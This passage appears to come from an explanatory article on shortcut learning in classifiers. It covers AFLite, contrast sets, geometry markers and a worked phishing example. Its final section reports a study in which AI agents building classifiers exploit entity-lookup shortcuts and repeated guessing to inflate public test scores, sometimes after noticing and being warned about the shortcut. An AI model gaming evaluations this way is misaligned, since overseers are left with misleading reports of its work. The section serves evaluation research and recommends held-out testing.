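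To tell an intended feature from a shortcut, we can ask whether changing only that feature would change the correct label. In a dataset of cows and camels, for example, the grass under a cow is a shortcut because the correct label is still "cow" if the grass is replaced with sand. Some features, such as slurs in hateful tweets, fall in between.

If the feature is unknown, partial-input baselines can narrow down where it is. The classifier's rare mistakes can also help. If nearly all the misclassified cows stand on sand, the background is a likely candidate.

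When no single feature is easy to learn, a high score may still be valid, since some concepts require many features. Duplicates and leakage are easier to check for. We can find the most similar training example for each test example and inspect the closest pairs. We can also keep everything from one person, device or publisher on the same side of the split and see whether the score drops.

### A worked example

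Suppose a company wants to detect phishing emails. It has 4,000 emails, half of them phishing emails from a public archive and half legitimate emails from its own inboxes. It sets aside 1,000 for testing. Before measuring the dataset's complexity, staff read 200 of the emails with the footers hidden and label 92% of them correctly.

A small language model trained on the other 3,000 emails scores 99% on the test set, well above the staff. The company trains the same model on one feature at a time. The easiest is a confidentiality notice that the company's mail server adds to outgoing messages. The notice predicts the label correctly 97% of the time. Deleting it from a legitimate email doesn't make the email phishing, so the notice is a shortcut. To check whether the model relies on it, the company moves the notices in the test set from the legitimate emails to the phishing ones, and accuracy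 falls to 35%.

The company deletes the notice from every email and retrains the model, which now scores 94%. No single remaining feature makes the task easy, so the company looks for duplicates. It finds 400 test emails that are near-copies of training emails, about half of them repeated scams and half automatic notifications. The model classifies all 400 correctly, but only 540 (90%) of the other 600.

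After the company removes the copies, 1,600 training emails remain. It splits their labels into blocks of 100, 100, 200, 400 and 800 and computes online codelengths for the notice and for the intended feature, which is what the sender asks the reader to do. To isolate the intended feature, people who can't see the labels summarise each request in one line, and the model receives only these summaries.

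| What the model sees | Loss in each block (bits per label) | Codelength | Noise | Rule cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality notice | 1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 410 | 320 | 90 | 97% |
| Summary of the request | 1, 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 | 920 | 640 | 280 | 91% |

The notice is both easier to learn and more predictive, so the crossover model gives no reason to expect that more emails of the same kind would make the model switch to the request. The company's report could read:

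The easiest feature was the confidentiality notice, which gave 97% accuracy with a 90-bit rule. The intended feature, what the email asks the reader to do, gave 91% with a 280-bit rule. Both measurements used the same small language model and 1,600 training emails. The model scored 99% on the original data and 90% on data without the notice or near-copies, compared with 92% for staff. It has not been tested on legitimate emails from other companies.

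All the legitimate emails come from one company, so the model may have reached 90% partly by recognising how that company's employees write.

### Removing a field

The simplest repair is to delete the notice, retrain the classifier and measure which feature is now the easiest. This often achieves little because other features carry the same information, as Verma found after deleting "(Reuters)" from the news articles.

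*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) includes a synthetic table in which deleting the identifier wouldn't stop a model from matching related rows. Each row has 50 numbers and the name of the entity it came from, such as a user or device. A model can use the name to look up the entity's other rows, which have similar target values. Without the names, it could still match rows by their numbers, because rows from the same entity are typically about 0.5 apart, while rows from different entities are about 10 apart.

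### Filtering out easy examples

Adversarial filtering removes examples that are easy for a simple classifier, on the assumption that many of them are easy because of shortcuts. Nobody has to identify the shortcuts first. A common method is AFLite. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced it for commonsense questions, and *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) tested it more widely.

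1. Train a model on a small part of the data and set that part aside. Use the model to turn each remaining example into a list of numbers.
2. Split the remaining examples at random many times. Each time, train a linear classifier on one part and use it to predict the labels of the other.
3. Give each example a predictability score, which is the share of its predictions that were correct.
4. Remove the examples with the highest scores, up to a fixed number, as long as their scores reach a threshold.
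5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until too few examples reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to a target size.

If the classifiers label an image of a cow on grass correctly in 19 of 20 predictions, the image's score is 0.95, and AFLite will probably remove it.

Le Bras and colleagues used the language model RoBERTa to filter SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, from 550,000 training examples to 92,000. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6%. Training on a random subset of the same size gave 88.3%, so the smaller amount of data explains little of the fall. The accuracy of a model that saw only the hypothesis, the second sentence in each pair, fell from 72.0% to 48.5%, well above the 33% expected from guessing. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, so the filter seems to have removed some examples that were easy without being flawed.

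The effect on other data was mixed. A milder filter, which kept 182,000 examples, helped on HANS, a test set designed to detect reliance on word overlap and similar cues. Accuracy on its three parts rose from 88%, 28% and 22% to 94%, 46% and 39%. On two other collections of test sentences, no score changed by more than three points. Le Bras and colleagues also filtered easy examples out of ImageNet, keeping 40% of its training images, and tested on ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult images. Training on the filtered images gave 10.4% accuracy, which was better than the 8.5% from a random 40% but worse than the 20.6% from all the images.

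### Data that is hard for the wrong reasons

Filtering can make a dataset hard mainly for the model that did the filtering. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered the test data for four language tasks with 18 different models. Nearly every model fell several places in the rankings on data filtered with the same pretrained model, and none rose. With the strongest filter, no model scored above 45% on MNLI, and the scores were so close that small differences changed the rankings.

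A filter can also reverse a shortcut instead of removing it. If we delete every photograph that a grass detector gets right, only cows on sand and camels on grass remain. The grass detector now scores 0%, but a classifier that predicts "camel" for grass and "cow" for sand would score 100%. AFLite reduces this risk by retraining its classifiers after every round.

One precaution is to filter with different models from those being tested. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a benchmark of factual accuracy, kept only the questions that five openly available models all got wrong, then evaluated proprietary models on them. This avoids penalising the filtering models, though the two groups of models may share weaknesses.

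Selecting the images that every classifier gets wrong doesn't solve the problem of wrong labels, because even a perfect model appears to fail when the recorded answer is wrong. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) studied 50,000 ImageNet images that other researchers had relabelled. About 11% of the original labels were wrong, compared with 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers got wrong. These numbers imply that the selection kept about 21% of the mislabelled images but less than 2% of the correctly labelled ones.

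The same thing happens with text. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) found wrong labels on 75% of the 45 examples with the highest loss under a large model in SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences.

Checking the labels of the surviving examples helps, because bad labels can make them look harder than they are. In Guo's study, 36 other classifiers averaged 22% accuracy on the images that at least 50 of the original 66 had missed. The same classifiers averaged 44%, which is still low, on the 444 of those images where two independent relabellings agreed that the picture showed only the labelled class. People reviewed ImageNet-A's images after filtering, and Guo found wrong labels on only about 10% of a sample, no more than in ImageNet as a whole.

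### Writing minimally changed examples

A contrast set adds test examples on which a shortcut should fail. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommend that the people who built a dataset write these themselves:

1. List the abilities the dataset is supposed to test.
2. Choose examples from the test set.
3. Edit each one slightly so that its correct label changes but everything else stays as similar as possible. Don't look at a model's answers while editing.
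4. Measure accuracy on the edited examples, and consistency, which is the share of sets in which the model gets the original and every edited version right.

Consistency is more informative than accuracy. Suppose each set contains a cow on grass and a camel on the same grass. A classifier that detects only grass labels both images "cow", so its accuracy is 50% and its consistency is 0%.

Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets. Most edits took one to three minutes, so editing 1,000 examples would take 17 to 50 hours. For IMDb, they rewrote film reviews to reverse the sentiment. BERT's accuracy was 93.8% on the original test set and 84.2% on the edited reviews, with a consistency of 77.8%. People scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited reviews, so the edited reviews weren't noticeably harder to understand.

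That isn't true of every contrast set. On Quoref, a reading comprehension dataset, the model's score fell by 15.1 points, but people's also fell by 6.8, so some of the model's drop may reflect harder or less clear questions. Gardner and colleagues also point out that a contrast set can reveal a failure but can't show that a model has learned the concept. The editors test only what they think of, and their edits may happen to change the model's shortcut along with the label. A contrast set also doesn't change the training data, so the next classifier may learn the same shortcut.

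### Collecting from more sources

Adding data from new sources can weaken a shortcut if each source contributes examples of every class, ideally in the same proportions. Testing on a source kept out of training is then a stricter test, as with a topic-disjoint split.

SNLI's premises are photo captions, while those in MNLI, a similar dataset, come from many kinds of writing. Le Bras and colleagues found that RoBERTa correctly labeled 72.0% of SNLI's examples from the hypothesis alone, but only 60.3% of MNLI's. MNLI's more varied sources may not explain the whole difference, because the datasets also differ in other ways.

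A score of 60.3% is also far above chance, probably because crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses for both datasets under similar instructions. Gardner and colleagues object more generally that data collected the same way will contain similar biases. More varied premises don't change how people write a contradiction. Changing how the data is produced may help more, as when Flood generated more varied attack traffic.

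Adding a source can even create a shortcut if its mix of classes differs from that of the other sources, as with the two hospitals in the pneumonia study and the single-class datasets among Fomin's prompts.

### Warning signs in the trained model

Dataset complexity can't explain why two classifiers trained on the same data transfer differently. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, look for warning signs in the classifier itself, using only data like its training data. They take the activations from the layer before the output, so that the images of each class form a cloud of points. They then estimate how many dimensions the activations would need for the clouds to remain separable by a flat boundary:

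*N* = *P* × *D* / (*Ψ* × (1 + 1/*R*²))

*P* is the number of classes, *D* is the effective dimension of the clouds, and *R* is their spread relative to their centres. The utility, *Ψ*, lies between 0 and 1 and falls when a network compresses the clouds more than it needs to. With ten classes, *D* = 10, *R* = 1 and *Ψ* = 0.9, *N* is about 56. Halving *D* halves *N*, so the original classes become easier to separate.

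However, Chou and colleagues found that a low *D* and a low *Ψ* predict worse results on new classes. They trained many networks on CIFAR-10, then fitted a new linear classifier on each network's activations to recognise the classes of another dataset. Networks with similar CIFAR-10 accuracy gave very different results on the second dataset, and those with a higher *D* and *Ψ* tended to do better. This may be because a network that squeezes each class into a few directions has discarded information needed to recognise other classes.

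They then tested the markers on 20 image networks that are each available with two sets of trained weights. The newer set is always more accurate on ImageNet. For 14 of the networks, the markers clearly indicated one set, and that set did better on other datasets in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). Choosing by ImageNet accuracy was right in 37% of comparisons across all 20 networks.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because the older weights transferred better in 85 of the same 126 comparisons (67%). The markers did better than a rule of always choosing the older weights only because of one network, for which they correctly indicated the newer ones.

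The markers predict how useful a network's activations are for new classes. They do not predict whether it will recognise a familiar animal against a new background, which is the kind of failure that most of the shortcuts described so far cause. When Chou and colleagues kept the classes the same but corrupted the images, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor. The markers also cannot be used to identify which feature is responsible for a failure. They may help in choosing between trained networks, but measuring individual features is more useful for repairing a dataset.

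### When AI agents build the classifier

All of these checks depend on someone wanting to find the shortcut. AI agents now build classifiers on their own by writing code, checking its score and trying again, often hundreds of times. Prasad and colleagues tested what seven such agents do when a shortcut raises that score. Each agent received a training set and a public test set, on which it could score its solution any number of times. The researchers kept a hidden test set without the shortcut.

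In the table with named entities, the target value is a sum of three parts:

target = part predictable from the 50 numbers + entity's own offset + noise

These account for 40%, 40% and 20% of the variance. If the total variance is 1, the best model that uses only the general pattern in the numbers has a typical error of √0.6, or about 0.77, on both test sets. Every entity in the public test set also has four rows in the training set. Averaging their targets captures the offset and lowers the error to about 0.5. The hidden test set contains only new entities, which have no training rows to average. Copying the average from an unrelated entity would give an error of about 1.36.

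According to two language models that judged the results, agents relied on a shortcut in 57.1% of runs. The rate was 82.5% for this table and 72.5% for a similar one that had near-copies but no names. A prompt that warned against duplicates, overlapping entities and other shortcuts lowered the overall rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Agents often mentioned the shortcut or questioned whether it was valid, but submitted the solution anyway.

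Prasad and colleagues call this reward hacking, which is fair for the runs where the agents were warned that future data would contain new entities. Without that warning, looking up a known customer's history can be sensible, though the public score is still misleading.

In a third table, the labels were coin flips, so no legitimate method could do better than 50%. Agents can still raise the public score by making many attempts and keeping the best. With the 20 public test rows in the smallest version, an agent that submitted 100 sets of random guesses would have an 88% chance of scoring 75% or higher at least once. The judges found reward hacking in only 16.3% of runs on this table, partly because they didn't count reading the public test labels if the final solution didn't use them.

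Any hidden test set would expose a score that came from repeated guessing. Detecting the entity shortcut requires a stricter test set, because a random sample of the original rows would contain the same entities as the training set, and the lookup would still work. Whoever checks an agent's classifier should therefore hold out data from entities or sources the agent has never seen, and score the classifier on it only after the agent has finished.
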